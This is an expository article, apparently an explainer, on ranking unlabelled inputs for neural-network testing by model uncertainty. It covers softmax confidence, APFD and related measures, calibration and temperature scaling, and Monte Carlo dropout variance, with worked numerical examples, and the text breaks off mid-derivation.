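# Choosing test inputs for neural networks by model uncertainty: softmax confidence and dropout variance

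## What is test input selection, and how is it judged?

Test input selection is the practice of choosing, from a large stock of unlabelled inputs, the few that people will label to test or improve a trained neural network. Selection is needed because developers can usually gather far more inputs than they have the resources to label. Most research on it concerns classifiers, networks that assign each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "cat" or "truck" for a photograph, or "positive" or "negative" for a film review. A popular method is to start with the inputs on which the network is least certain, on the hypothesis that it gets those wrong most often.

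A neural network is a chain of layers, each a set of simple computing units called neurons, and training adjusts the weights on the connections between them. The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score per class. Scores can be negative or very large, so most classifiers pass them through the softmax function, which turns them into probabilities. For K classes with scores $z_1, ..., z_K$, the probability of class j is

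$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k}}$$

The exponential makes every value positive, and dividing by the sum makes the values add up to 1. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The network predicts the class with the highest probability, and that probability (0.67 in the example) is called the maximum softmax probability, or MaxP. A low MaxP means an uncertain prediction. The formula doesn't guarantee that predictions with a MaxP of 0.67 are right 67% of the time.

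Checking a network's prediction requires a label, the correct class, which someone has to supply. *DeepGini* (Feng, Wan and colleagues, 2019) reports that labelling ImageNet, a collection of millions of photographs in more than 20,000 categories, took more than 49,000 workers from 167 countries about nine years. Medical images need an expert, and careful projects have several people check each label. *Input Prioritization for Testing Neural Networks* (Byun, Sharma and colleagues, 2019) notes that anyone who could produce the labels automatically would not need the network. Computation takes very little time by comparison. In *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization*, Weiss and Tonella (2022) ranked a whole test set of handwritten digits by the network's own output in under two seconds.

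Ma, Papadakis and colleagues (2019) state the problem in its usual form in *Test Selection for Deep Learning Systems*. Developers have an arbitrarily large pool of unlabelled inputs and must choose which k of them to label, where k is the labelling budget. Some methods return only a subset of that size. Others, called test prioritisation methods, rank the entire pool, and the tester labels the top k. Ranking has the practical advantage that labelling can stop at any point and the labels so far will still have gone to the inputs ranked highest.

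Most studies fix the labelling budget k in advance, but in practice testers aren't given a sensible k. In *AdaStop*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) replace the fixed budget with a stopping rule. They assign a cost c to each label and a value v to each error found, keep estimating the rate at which new labels reveal errors, and stop once it falls below c/v. If a label costs one dollar and an error is worth twenty, labelling ends when fewer than one new label in twenty reveals an error. In their experiments, the rule found 65–84% of the errors with 9–31% of the labelling budget.

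### Three aims

Which inputs are the best ones to label depends on what the labels are for. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives*, distinguish three purposes and attach a measure to each:

- Fault detection: pick the k inputs on which the network's accuracy is lowest. The measure is the number of misclassified inputs among them.
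- Performance estimation: pick the k inputs on which accuracy comes closest to accuracy on the whole pool. The measure is the gap between the two figures.
- Retraining guidance: pick the k inputs that, once labelled and used for further training, raise accuracy the most. The measure is the gain on the part of the pool that nobody selected, since a gain on the selected inputs could be mere memorisation.

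Finding errors conflicts with estimating accuracy, because a tester who labelled only errors would estimate the network's accuracy at zero. Retraining differs from both because, as Weiss and Tonella note, a developer choosing training data cares less about whether the network gets an input wrong than about whether the original training data held too few inputs like it. Inputs the network gets wrong are often underrepresented in the training data, but not necessarily.

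Studies have not always separated the three aims. Byun and colleagues proposed a single ranking for all of them. Zhang and colleagues compared 15 methods, including random choice. Earlier studies had tried nine of the other 14 for only one aim and the remaining five for only two. Papers also differ in what they mean by "selection". In the survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), it means picking data for retraining, while Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality*, use it for picking any subset under a budget.

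Most studies count every misclassified input as one fault, and the standard measures of a ranking rely on that count. Zhang and colleagues instead use "fault" to mean the underlying cause, which may produce many misclassifications. They estimate the number of causes by grouping misclassified inputs with similar features into clusters and counting the clusters. Fifty misclassified sevens with the same odd shape would then count as one fault instead of fifty. As a check, they retrained a digit classifier on most of one cluster. Its accuracy rose by 67% on average on the rest of that cluster and by 21% on other clusters.

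### The usual datasets

Nearly all the evidence comes from a few public datasets, most of them images; 23 of the 26 papers that Zhang and colleagues surveyed used image data. The ones that recur are:

- MNIST: 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits, 10,000 of them for testing.
- Fashion-MNIST: ten kinds of clothing, in the same format and numbers as MNIST.
- CIFAR-10: 60,000 small colour images of animals and vehicles in ten classes, 10,000 of them for testing.
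- CIFAR-10-C: CIFAR-10 images with artificial noise, blur, weather effects and digital distortion.
- IMDB: film reviews, which a classifier sorts into positive and negative.

CIFAR-10-C simulates distribution shift, a difference between a network's training data and the data it now receives. Many studies also use adversarial inputs, which are deliberately and slightly altered to make the network make a mistake.

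These tasks are easy by current standards, but Ma and colleagues see that as an advantage, because selection is most useful when errors are rare. Their LeNet, a small image classifier, reached 99.05% accuracy on MNIST, which leaves about 95 errors among 10,000 test images. A tester who labelled 100 of those images at random would expect to find about one error.

### Measures of a good ranking

The commonest measure is the average percentage of faults detected, or APFD. Plot the share of faults found against the share of the pool labelled so far, and APFD is the area under the line. A ranking that puts the faults early makes the line climb early and the area large. For a pool of N inputs with M faults, where $TF_i$ is the rank of the i-th fault,

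$$APFD = 1 - \frac{TF_1 + TF_2 + ... + TF_M}{N M} + \frac{1}{2N}$$

If ten inputs contain two faults, ranked 1st and 4th, the ranks add up to 5 and NM is 20, so APFD is 1 − 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.80. A perfect order ranks the faults 1st and 2nd, which gives 1 − 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.90.

The perfect order scores below 1 because a tester labels one input at a time and so can't find every fault at once. In general, the ranks of the faults in a perfect order add up to M(M+1)/2, so the best possible APFD is 1 − M/(2N). The worst order, with every fault at the end, scores M/(2N). A random order averages 0.50 whatever the error rate, since the average rank of a fault is then (N+1)/2.

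The maximum possible APFD therefore falls as the network's accuracy falls. One MNIST classifier in the study by Zhang and colleagues is 98.68% accurate, which allows an APFD of up to 99.3%. The CIFAR-10 classifier that Li and colleagues used is 80.3% accurate, which limits APFD to about 90%. Another classifier in Zhang and colleagues' study was only 42.89% accurate on a pool of film reviews, half of them adversarial, so the maximum APFD for that pool was 71.4%. An APFD of 70% would be nearly perfect for those reviews but poor for MNIST.

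Some authors rescale the measure to remove this effect. Feng and colleagues stretch the range so that the worst order scores 0 and the perfect order 1. Byun and colleagues add up the running count of faults found after each label and divide by the same sum for the perfect order, but still call the result APFD. The three versions give the following scores for the ten-input pool.

| Order | Raw APFD | Feng and colleagues | Byun and colleagues |
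|---|---|---|---|
| Faults 1st and 2nd (perfect) | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Faults 1st and 4th | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Random, on average | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Faults 9th and 10th (worst) | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.16 |

The same ranking can therefore score 0.89 in one paper and 0.80 in another, and on the last scale even a random order scores above 0.50.

APFD also depends on the whole ranking, including the many inputs that nobody will label. Test-relative coverage depends only on the part within the budget. It is the number of faults found within the budget, divided by the smaller of the budget and the total number of faults. This divisor is the most faults that could be found within the budget, so a perfect ranking scores 1 at every budget. In the ten-input example with faults ranked 1st and 4th, labeling the first three inputs finds one of the two faults, which gives a score of 0.50.

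Which ranking is better can depend on which of the two measures is used. Suppose one method ranks the two faults 1st and 10th, and another ranks them 3rd and 4th. The second method has the higher APFD, 0.70 to 0.50, but with a budget of two labels, the first method finds a fault and the second finds none. For a team with a small budget, test-relative coverage at that budget is more relevant, but it can change sharply with one label more or less, which is a reason to report it at several budgets. Li and colleagues report it at budgets from 1% to 90% of the pool.

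Ma and colleagues use a third measure, the Kendall correlation between a method's score and whether the network misclassified each input. It compares pairs of inputs, one misclassified and one classified correctly. The correlation rises with each pair in which the misclassified input has the more uncertain score, and falls with each pair in which the correctly classified input does. A value of 0 means that the score and the errors are unrelated. They chose this measure because it depends only on the order of the inputs, not on the size of the scores, so the result does not depend on a particular budget.

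Like APFD, Kendall's tau cannot reach 1 here, because any two inputs that the network gets right are tied, as are any two it gets wrong. Even with tau-b, which corrects for ties, a perfect ranking of the ten-input pool scores only 0.60. For a large pool with 10% faults the maximum is about 0.42, and it falls further as errors get rarer. A good ranking may therefore have a low correlation.

### From code coverage to uncertainty

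APFD comes from ordinary software testing, where engineers with thousands of tests want to run first the ones most likely to fail. They have traditionally chosen tests by code coverage, the share of a program's code that a test executes. Code coverage is useless for neural networks, because a network runs much the same code on every input and what it has learned is stored in its weights. Early work on testing networks therefore adapted the idea. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, introduced neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that a test input or test set activates above some threshold. In most of the systems they tested, a single random input executed 100% of the code but activated fewer than 10% of the neurons.

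Neuron coverage measures how thorough a whole test set is, rather than helping to pick single inputs to label. Some variants cannot be used to choose single inputs. One counts the k most active neurons in each layer, and every input has exactly k of these per layer, so all inputs get the same score, as Feng and colleagues point out.

In 2019 several groups turned to uncertainty instead. Byun and colleagues ranked inputs by how evenly the softmax spreads probability over the classes, and also by how much the network's output varies under Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random neurons on each run. Feng and colleagues proposed the Gini score, one minus the sum of the squared class probabilities. Ma and colleagues tested MaxP and the variance of the class probabilities under dropout. Machine-learning researchers had long used similar scores in active learning, to choose the examples whose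 labels would most help a model still in training. The 2019 papers applied them to trained networks, mainly to expose errors.

Ma and colleagues also gave a reason to expect this to work. They argued that classifiers make their mistakes where the regions of two classes overlap or lie close together, so a tester should look near the boundaries between classes rather than try to activate as many neurons as possible. On this view, the more uncertain a network is about an input, the closer that input lies to a boundary and the more likely the network is to misclassify it.

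## Why might a low softmax probability signal an error?

If MaxP were exactly the probability that the network's prediction is right, an input with a MaxP of 0.60 would be a fault with probability 0.40, and the expected number of faults in any set of inputs would be the sum of 1 − MaxP over the set. A tester who can label k inputs would then maximize the expected number of faults by choosing the k inputs with the lowest MaxP. This is true for every k, so the tester could use the same ranking however many inputs they can label.

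For example, suppose five inputs have MaxP values of 0.99, 0.95, 0.90, 0.60 and 0.50, and the budget allows two labels. Labelling the two inputs with the lowest values gives 0.40 + 0.50 = 0.90 expected faults, compared with 0.42 for two inputs picked at random.

To choose inputs, a tester only needs MaxP to rank them correctly, which it does whenever the error rate falls as MaxP rises. If a network gets 90% of its predictions right when MaxP is 0.99 and 60% right when MaxP is 0.80, both values are too high, but the input at 0.80 is still the better one to label. Conversely, a network that gave every input a MaxP of 0.90 and got 90% of them right would have accurate probabilities, but they would be useless for choosing inputs because every input would tie.

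Even when these probabilities are accurate in this sense, a better ranking may exist. A model that is right 90% of the time on average when MaxP is 0.90 may fail far more often on some recognisable group of those inputs, such as photographs taken at night. A tester who can identify such a group can improve on the MaxP ranking.

### The 2016 baseline

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, used labelled test sets to check whether classifiers' wrong predictions tend to have lower MaxP than their right ones. Their main measure was AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the chance that a randomly chosen correct prediction has a higher MaxP than a randomly chosen wrong one. An uninformative score would get 50%. MaxP got 97% on MNIST, 93% on CIFAR-10, 87% on CIFAR-100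 (a harder relative of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes) and 82% on IMDB film reviews.

AUROC equals the rescaled APFD that Feng and colleagues use. Both are the share of pairs, each with one fault and one correctly classified input, in which the fault ranks higher. In the ten-input pool with faults ranked 1st and 4th, that is 14 of 16 pairs, or 0.88.

The wrong predictions still had a high MaxP, averaging 86% for MNIST and 80% for CIFAR-10. Hendrycks and Gimpel took this as a sign that MaxP is misleading when read as a probability. This is weak evidence by itself, because a network that gave every input a MaxP of 98% and was right 98% of the time would have accurate probabilities, yet its errors would also average 98%. A study a year later provided better evidence by comparing MaxP with accuracy directly.

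### Closeness to a boundary

The boundary between two classes is the set of inputs for which both classes get the same raw score, with no other class scoring higher. A tie in raw scores becomes a tie in probabilities, so MaxP cannot exceed 0.50 there. Away from the boundary, the ratio of the two probabilities depends only on the gap between the raw scores:

$$\frac{p_1}{p_2} = e^{z_1 - z_2}$$

A gap of 1 between the two largest logits makes the top class 2.7 times as probable as the runner-up, and a gap of 5 makes it 148 times as probable. Near a decision boundary, where this gap is close to zero, a small change to the input can change the prediction. If mistakes cluster near the boundaries, as Ma and colleagues argue, the inputs with a low MaxP are the ones to check.

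This reasoning can fail for inputs unlike the training data, because MaxP reflects an input's distance from the decision boundary, not its distance from the training examples. Suppose a network separates cats from dogs by a single feature x, and the two raw scores differ by x, so that MaxP is $1/(1+e^{-|x|})$. All the training photographs have x between −3 and 3. A photograph at 0.5 gets a MaxP of 0.62, and one at 3 gets 0.95. An input at 10, far outside the training range, gets 0.99995.

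Real networks can behave in a similar way. Many consist largely of rectified linear units, which output zero for negative values and pass positive values through unchanged. Along a straight line leading away from the data, such a network's raw scores eventually change at a constant rate, so the gap between the top two usually keeps growing. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) lists this among the main reasons for overconfident predictions far from the training data.

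Hendrycks and Gimpel's MNIST classifier gave random noise an average MaxP of 91%, but a real digit had a higher MaxP than a noise image 90% of the time. Images of typeface characters averaged 92%, and a digit scored higher than a character 85% of the time. A tester ranking inputs by MaxP would therefore have found many of these foreign inputs in that experiment, but the boundary argument does not guarantee this.

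### Margin, entropy and the Gini score

MaxP ignores how the rest of the probability is spread over the other classes. Three other common scores take at least part of it into account. With the class probabilities sorted so that $p_{(1)}$ is MaxP and $p_{(2)}$ is the runner-up, they are

$$\text{Margin} = p_{(1)} - p_{(2)}$$

$$\text{Entropy} = -\sum_{j=1}^{K} p_j \ln p_j$$

$$\text{Gini score} = 1 - \sum_{j=1}^{K} p_j^2$$

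A small margin, a high entropy or a high Gini score means the prediction is uncertain. Entropy and the Gini score are zero when one class has all the probability and largest when all classes have equal probability.

Feng and colleagues justify the Gini score by comparing the network's class probabilities to the proportions of shapes in a bag. If a bag holds 90% triangles and 10% circles, and someone draws a shape, puts it back and draws again, the two shapes differ with probability 1 − (0.9² + 0.1²) = 0.18. If the bag is half triangles and half circles, they differ with probability 0.50. The Gini score is the probability that two classes drawn in the same way, according to the class probabilities, differ. Feng and colleagues take this probability as a measure of how likely the network is to be wrong.

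If the softmax probabilities are correct, the network's prediction is wrong with probability 1 − MaxP. The Gini score is instead the error rate of a classifier that draws its answer at random from those probabilities. Feng and colleagues proved that the Gini score has a single maximum, at equal probabilities, but Weiss and Tonella point out that 1 − MaxP does too. Feng and colleagues grant that entropy is nearly equivalent to their score, but prefer squares because they are simpler to explain and compute than logarithms.

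With two classes, MaxP, margin, entropy and Gini score all rank inputs by uncertainty in the same order. If MaxP is p, the other class has probability 1 − p, so the margin is 2p − 1, the Gini score is 2p(1 − p), and the entropy also depends only on p. As p rises from 0.5 to 1, the margin rises and the Gini score and entropy fall. Consistent with this, Weiss and Tonella found that all four scores had an APFD of 73.52% on IMDB, a two-class task.

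With more classes the orders can differ. Here are three inputs to a four-class network:

| Input | Class probabilities | MaxP | Margin | Entropy | Gini score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50, 0.48, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.79 | 0.52 |
| B | 0.55, 0.15, 0.15, 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 1.18 | 0.63 |
| C | 0.45, 0.25, 0.15, 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 1.28 | 0.69 |

MaxP ranks the three predictions C, A, B from most to least uncertain. Margin ranks them A, C, B because the top two classes in A have nearly equal probabilities. Entropy and the Gini score rank them C, B, A because A assigns almost no probability to two of the four classes, while B assigns some to all four.

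Entropy and the Gini score rank inputs the same way here, but not always. An input with probabilities 0.50, 0.50, 0 and 0 has a Gini score of 0.50 and an entropy of 0.69. An input with probabilities 0.70, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.10 has a Gini score of 0.48 and an entropy of 0.94. The first input is more uncertain by the Gini score and the second by entropy, because entropy gives more weight to small probabilities.

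If the probabilities in the table are correct, MaxP ranks the inputs in the right order by their chance of error, which is 0.55 for C, 0.50 for A and 0.45 for B. The other scores do almost as well. If only two inputs can be labeled, MaxP and margin both pick A and C, for 1.05 expected faults, while the Gini score and entropy pick B and C, for 1.00. Another score is preferable to MaxP only if the softmax probabilities are wrong in a way that the score partly corrects, and only experiments can show whether it does.

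### Calibration and overconfidence

A classifier is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is right: of 100 predictions with a MaxP of 0.80, about 80 should be correct. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write this condition as

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1}$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the predicted class, Y the correct one and $\hat{P}$ is MaxP. Their main measure of how far a classifier falls short is the expected calibration error, or ECE. They sort the predictions into 15 bins of equal width by MaxP, take the gap between average MaxP and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of predictions. If half the predictions average 0.95 and are right 85% of the time, and the other half average 0.75 and are right 70% of the time, the ECE is half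 of 10 points plus half of 5, or 7.5%.

Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found in 2005 that the neural networks of their day were typically well calibrated on two-class tasks. Guo and colleagues found that this no longer held. LeNet, from the 1990s, had an ECE of 4.85% on CIFAR-100. The 110-layer ResNet, which is much deeper and more accurate, had an ECE of 16.53% because its average MaxP was far above its accuracy. Most of the networks they tried, on both images and text, had an ECE between 4% and 10%.

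Calibration got worse with deeper and wider networks, with batch normalisation (a technique that keeps the signals between layers on a steady scale during training), and with less weight decay (a penalty on large weights). Guo and colleagues suggested a mechanism, though they did not claim to have shown causes. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. Once a large network classifies almost every training example correctly, it can still reduce this loss by pushing those probabilities closer to 1. During one CIFAR-100 run, the test error fell from 29% to 27% while the loss on test data got worse, so the network was classifying better but its probabilities were becoming less accurate.

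Memorisation may not fully explain overconfidence. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* cites a result by Bai and colleagues that logistic regression, a far simpler classifier than a neural network, is inherently overconfident even with plenty of data and few parameters.

### Temperature scaling

Guo and colleagues also popularised the standard remedy. Temperature scaling divides every raw score by one positive number T, the temperature, before the softmax:

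$$p_j^{(T)} = \frac{e^{z_j/T}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 evens out the probabilities, and one below 1 sharpens them. Raw scores of 2, 1 and 0 give a MaxP of 0.67 at T = 1, 0.51 at T = 2 and 0.87 at T = 0.5. The largest raw score stays the largest, so temperature doesn't change the predicted class or the accuracy.

The developer chooses T on labelled data that the network did not train on, by minimising the same loss as in training. Adjusting this one parameter reduced the ECE of the 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 from 16.53% to 1.26%. Matrix scaling, a more flexible method with thousands of parameters, overfitted the small validation set and raised the ECE to 25.49%. Matrix scaling can also change the predicted class. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) proved in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that temperature scaling is the only linear rescaling that never changes the predicted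 class. They also show that it works without the raw scores, since raising each class probability to the power 1/T and dividing by the sum of the results gives the same probabilities.

Fitting T requires labelled examples, and a very accurate network can need many of them. Mattei and Loureiro show that if the network gets every calibration example right, the best-fitting temperature is zero, which gives every predicted class a probability of 1. The LeNet that Ma and colleagues trained has about a 38% chance of making no errors on a random sample of 100 MNIST digits. Mattei and Loureiro also mention a simple safeguard, which is not to let T fall below 1.

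### How well calibrated are recent classifiers?

Some recent image classifiers are underconfident, meaning they are right more often than their MaxP implies. This is the opposite of the fault Guo and colleagues found. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) tested six kinds of network on ImageNet's 1,000-class task and found that the three newer ones (ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT) were underconfident. ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 9.4%, while the older Vision Transformer had an accuracy of 81.8% and an ECE of 3.8%. Temperature scaling reduced their ECEs to 1.6% and 2.1%. ECE measures only the size of the gap between confidence and accuracy, so it doesn't show whether a network is overconfident or underconfident.

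Distribution shift changes how well networks are calibrated. When Hekler and colleagues corrupted the images, accuracy fell faster than MaxP, so the underconfident networks became better calibrated and the overconfident ones worse. A temperature fitted on clean images then made calibration worse, raising EVA's ECE by 1.8 and 3.4 points at the two most severe levels of corruption. The ranking of networks changed again on four sets of medical images, where convolutional networks were better calibrated than transformers, regardless of generation.

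For text, specialised classifiers can be much better calibrated than general language models. *Error Detection for PET/CT Radiology Reports* (2026) covers models that judge whether a medical report contains an inconsistency. Versions of BERT, a language model that developers usually train further for one task, had an ECE of 2.7–3.3% with at least six layers and 16.5% with four. The general models Gemma and Llama had large gaps between confidence and accuracy on the same task.

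Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal (2026), in *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification*, tested general models that classify a text from a few labelled examples in the prompt, with no further training. They computed the class probabilities from the probabilities the model gives to the words of each label. With randomly chosen examples, the average ECE was 25.7% for Phi-4-mini, 20.9% for Gemma-4-E4B, 12.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 10.2% for Qwen3.5-9B. Fitting a temperature to the examples in the prompt lowered all four averages to between 6.7% and 9.1%. Adding more examples usually improved accuracy but did little for calibration.

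Dhar and colleagues tested only one closed model, partly because commercial services reveal few of their models' probabilities. Without them, a tester cannot compute MaxP. Decision models may make this less of an obstacle. These services take a question with a fixed list of answers and return a probability for each answer. Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification*, date the first releases to September and October 2026 and caution that the makers of the closed ones don't document how they compute the probabilities.

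### Does calibration change the ranking?

A calibration method that passes MaxP through an increasing function leaves the order of the inputs exactly as it was, and so leaves a tester with the same inputs to label. Temperature scaling acts on the raw scores instead. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025), on classifiers that decline to answer when uncertain, gives a formula that makes its effect easy to see. If $z_*$ is the largest raw score, then

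$$\text{MaxP}_T = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j \neq *} e^{-(z_* - z_j)/T}}$$

With two classes the sum has one term. MaxP then depends only on the gap between the two raw scores, and it rises with that gap at every temperature. A network can therefore be badly overconfident on a two-class task and still have exactly the ranking it would have after temperature scaling. With three or more classes there are several gaps, and changing T changes how much each one counts. The inputs A, B and C from the table above show how far this can go:

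| Input | MaxP at T = 0.5 | MaxP at T = 1 | MaxP at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| B | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| C | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Order, most uncertain first | A, C, B | C, A, B | C, B, A |

At T = 0.5, MaxP ranks the inputs in the same order as margin did, and at T = 2 it ranks them in the same order as entropy and the Gini score. At a very low temperature, the smallest gap dominates the sum, so MaxP ranks inputs by how far the top raw score exceeds the second highest. At a very high temperature, all the gaps count equally, so MaxP ranks inputs by how far the top raw score exceeds the average. Choosing among the four scores is therefore somewhat like choosing a temperature.

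Researchers disagree about how much this reordering matters in practice. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* claims that temperature scaling can reorder only a vanishingly small subset of inputs, those whose sums in the formula happen to be equal at the new temperature. That condition is too narrow, because equal sums only mean that two inputs tie at that temperature. The two swap places if their tie falls anywhere between the old temperature and the new one, as it does for A and B between 1 and 2. By contrast, *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (2024) argues that comparisons between softmax-based scores are shaky, because rescaling the raw scores can make such a score look better or worse without changing accuracy, and no particular scale is the natural one.

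The temperature that makes MaxP match accuracy may not be the one that ranks faults best. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023) therefore tunes T on labelled data to optimize the ranking itself. It also notes that ranking inputs by the gap between their two highest raw scores, before softmax, removes the need to choose a temperature, because the order is the same at every temperature.

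## What does dropout variance add?

Dropout variance estimates how much a prediction depends on the network's particular weights. MaxP doesn't measure this because it comes from a single run with one fixed set of weights. Training the network again would produce somewhat different weights, and a prediction that stays the same deserves more trust than one that changes. Switching off random neurons takes the place of retraining and takes less computation.

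### Dropout in training and in testing

Dropout was originally a way to reduce overfitting, in which a network memorises its training examples instead of learning patterns that apply to new ones. On each training pass, the algorithm randomly switches off each neuron in a layer with a fixed probability, called the dropout rate, and makes a new random selection for the next pass. At a rate of 0.35, about 65 neurons in a layer of 100 stay on. Since any neuron may be off, training favours weights that still work without it.

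*Deeply Uncertain* (2020), a comparison of uncertainty methods, explains that dropout is normally used only during training. For ordinary predictions, all the neurons stay on, and the software scales the weights down so that each layer receives signals of about the same size as in training. The network therefore gives one answer per input.

Monte Carlo dropout keeps the random switching on while the network makes predictions. It has four steps:

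1. Choose a dropout rate and a number of runs, R.
2. Switch off random neurons at that rate, run the input through what remains of the network, and record the class probabilities.
3. Repeat with a fresh random draw until there are R sets of probabilities.
4. Average the sets to get a prediction, and measure their spread to get an uncertainty score.

Each random draw of neurons to drop leaves a different sub-network, and a single layer of ten neurons has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible ones. In *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, Gal and Ghahramani (2015) named this procedure Monte Carlo dropout and gave it a theoretical basis. They stress that it needs no change to a network already trained with dropout and that the runs can be done in parallel.

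### The Bayesian reading

Gal and Ghahramani's concern was that a high softmax probability can hide a great deal of uncertainty, especially for inputs far from the training data. Their proposed solution comes from Bayesian statistics, which treats the weights as unknown quantities. The statistician starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the weights before seeing any data, and the training data D turn it into a posterior, the distribution after seeing them. The prediction for an input x is then an average over all possible weights w:

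$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid D)\, dw$$

Nobody can compute this integral for a large network. The usual workaround is variational inference, which replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution q(w) and adjusts q to be as close to the posterior as possible. Gal and Ghahramani chose as q the distribution that dropout produces, a set of weight matrices with random columns set to zero. Bringing q closer to the posterior then means minimising the sum of two terms. The first is the prediction error on the training data, averaged over random draws from q. Drawing one sub-network per training example estimates this average. The second is a penalty on q's distance from the prior, which takes the form of weight decay.

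These two terms are the loss that developers minimise when they train with dropout and weight decay. On this reading, ordinary dropout training fits q, and each run of Monte Carlo dropout draws one set of weights from q. The average over R runs approximates the integral. The Bayesian model that q approximates is a deep Gaussian process, a stack of probability distributions over functions.

Gal and Ghahramani trained networks on about 200 measurements of carbon dioxide in the air at Mauna Loa, Hawaii, and tested their predictions beyond the range of the data. Far from the data, the ordinary network predicted a senseless value with high confidence. With Monte Carlo dropout, the prediction was still senseless, but it varied widely between runs, which indicated that it was unreliable.

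### Two kinds of uncertainty

A prediction can be uncertain because the data are ambiguous or because the network has learned too little about inputs of that kind. Uncertainty from ambiguous data is called aleatoric. A scrawled digit that could be a 4 or a 9 stays ambiguous however many digits the network trains on. Uncertainty from limited knowledge of the weights is called epistemic, and more training data can reduce it.

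A MaxP of 0.55 may mean that the digit is ambiguous or that the network has seen few digits like it. Dropout variance is meant to capture only the second, epistemic kind of uncertainty. According to Ma and colleagues, the class probabilities reflect how far an input lies from the class boundary, while dropout variance reflects how unsure the network is about where that boundary lies.

Both kinds of uncertainty cause misclassifications, so a tester looking for misclassified inputs has no reason to ignore ambiguous ones, though a developer looking for training data might.

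### Scores from repeated runs

Several scores summarise the R sets of probabilities. Write $p_j^{(t)}$ for the probability of class j in run t, $\bar{p}_j$ for its average over the runs, and K for the number of classes. Dropout variance is the variance of each class probability over the runs, averaged over the classes:

$$\text{Var} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} \frac{1}{R}\sum_{t=1}^{R}\left(p_j^{(t)} - \bar{p}_j\right)^2$$

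Ma and colleagues use this score and two others. Weighted variance is Var divided by MaxP, which they added because plain variance ignores the distance to the class boundary. The third score discards the probabilities and counts votes. Each run votes for its most probable class, $h_j$ is the share of votes for class j, and the score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another, between the votes and an even split:

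$$\text{Divergence} = \sum_{j=1}^{K} h_j \ln\frac{h_j}{1/K}$$

The divergence simplifies to ln K minus the entropy of the votes. A low divergence means that the runs disagree, so a tester labels the inputs with the lowest values first.

Weiss and Tonella also count votes, but they use the variation ratio, which is one minus the share of votes for the most popular class. This is the same calculation as 1 − MaxP, with vote shares in place of probabilities. The variation ratio and the divergence always rank inputs in the same order when there are two classes, but can rank them differently when there are more. The same is true of MaxP and entropy.

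The last score is mutual information, the amount that learning the true label would tell us about the weights. It is the entropy H of the averaged probabilities minus the average entropy of the single runs:

$$\text{MI} = H(\bar{p}) - \frac{1}{R}\sum_{t=1}^{R} H\!\left(p^{(t)}\right)$$

If every run gives the same probabilities, the two terms are equal, so the score is zero however uncertain the prediction is. The score is high when each run is confident but the runs favour different classes. The review *Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020) describes the use of this score in Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement (BALD), a method for choosing training data.

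The table shows three inputs to a two-class network, with five dropout runs each. To compute the weighted variance, we assume that MaxP in the ordinary run equals its average over the five dropout runs.

| | Unstable | Confident | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class 1 probability in each run | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.97, 0.98, 0.96, 0.99, 0.95 | 0.51, 0.52, 0.53, 0.54, 0.55 |
| Average | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.53 |
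| Dropout variance | 0.068 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |
| Weighted variance | 0.113 | 0.0002 | 0.0004 |
| Votes | 3 to 2 | 5 to 0 | 5 to 0 |
| Divergence | 0.020 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Variation ratio | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| Mutual information | 0.151 | 0.004 | 0.0004 |

For the unstable input, the class 1 probabilities differ from their average by 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, −0.2 and −0.4. The squares of these differences add up to 0.34, so the variance is 0.34/5 = 0.068. Each class 2 probability is one minus the class 1 probability, so class 2 has the same variance and the average over both classes is also 0.068. The votes split 0.6 to 0.4, so the divergence is 0.6 ln 1.2 + 0.4 ln 0.8 = 0.020. The confident input's votes are unanimous, so its divergence is ln 2 = 0.693, the highest possible for two classes.

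All five scores pick the unstable input first, and MaxP would have picked the ambiguous one.

### Overlap with MaxP

Dropout variance is partly another way of measuring MaxP, because a probability near 0 or 1 has little room to vary. With two classes, let p be the class 1 probability and z the gap between the two raw scores, or logit. A small change in z changes p by p(1 − p) times as much, so

$$\text{var}(p) \approx \left[p(1-p)\right]^2 \times \text{var}(z)$$

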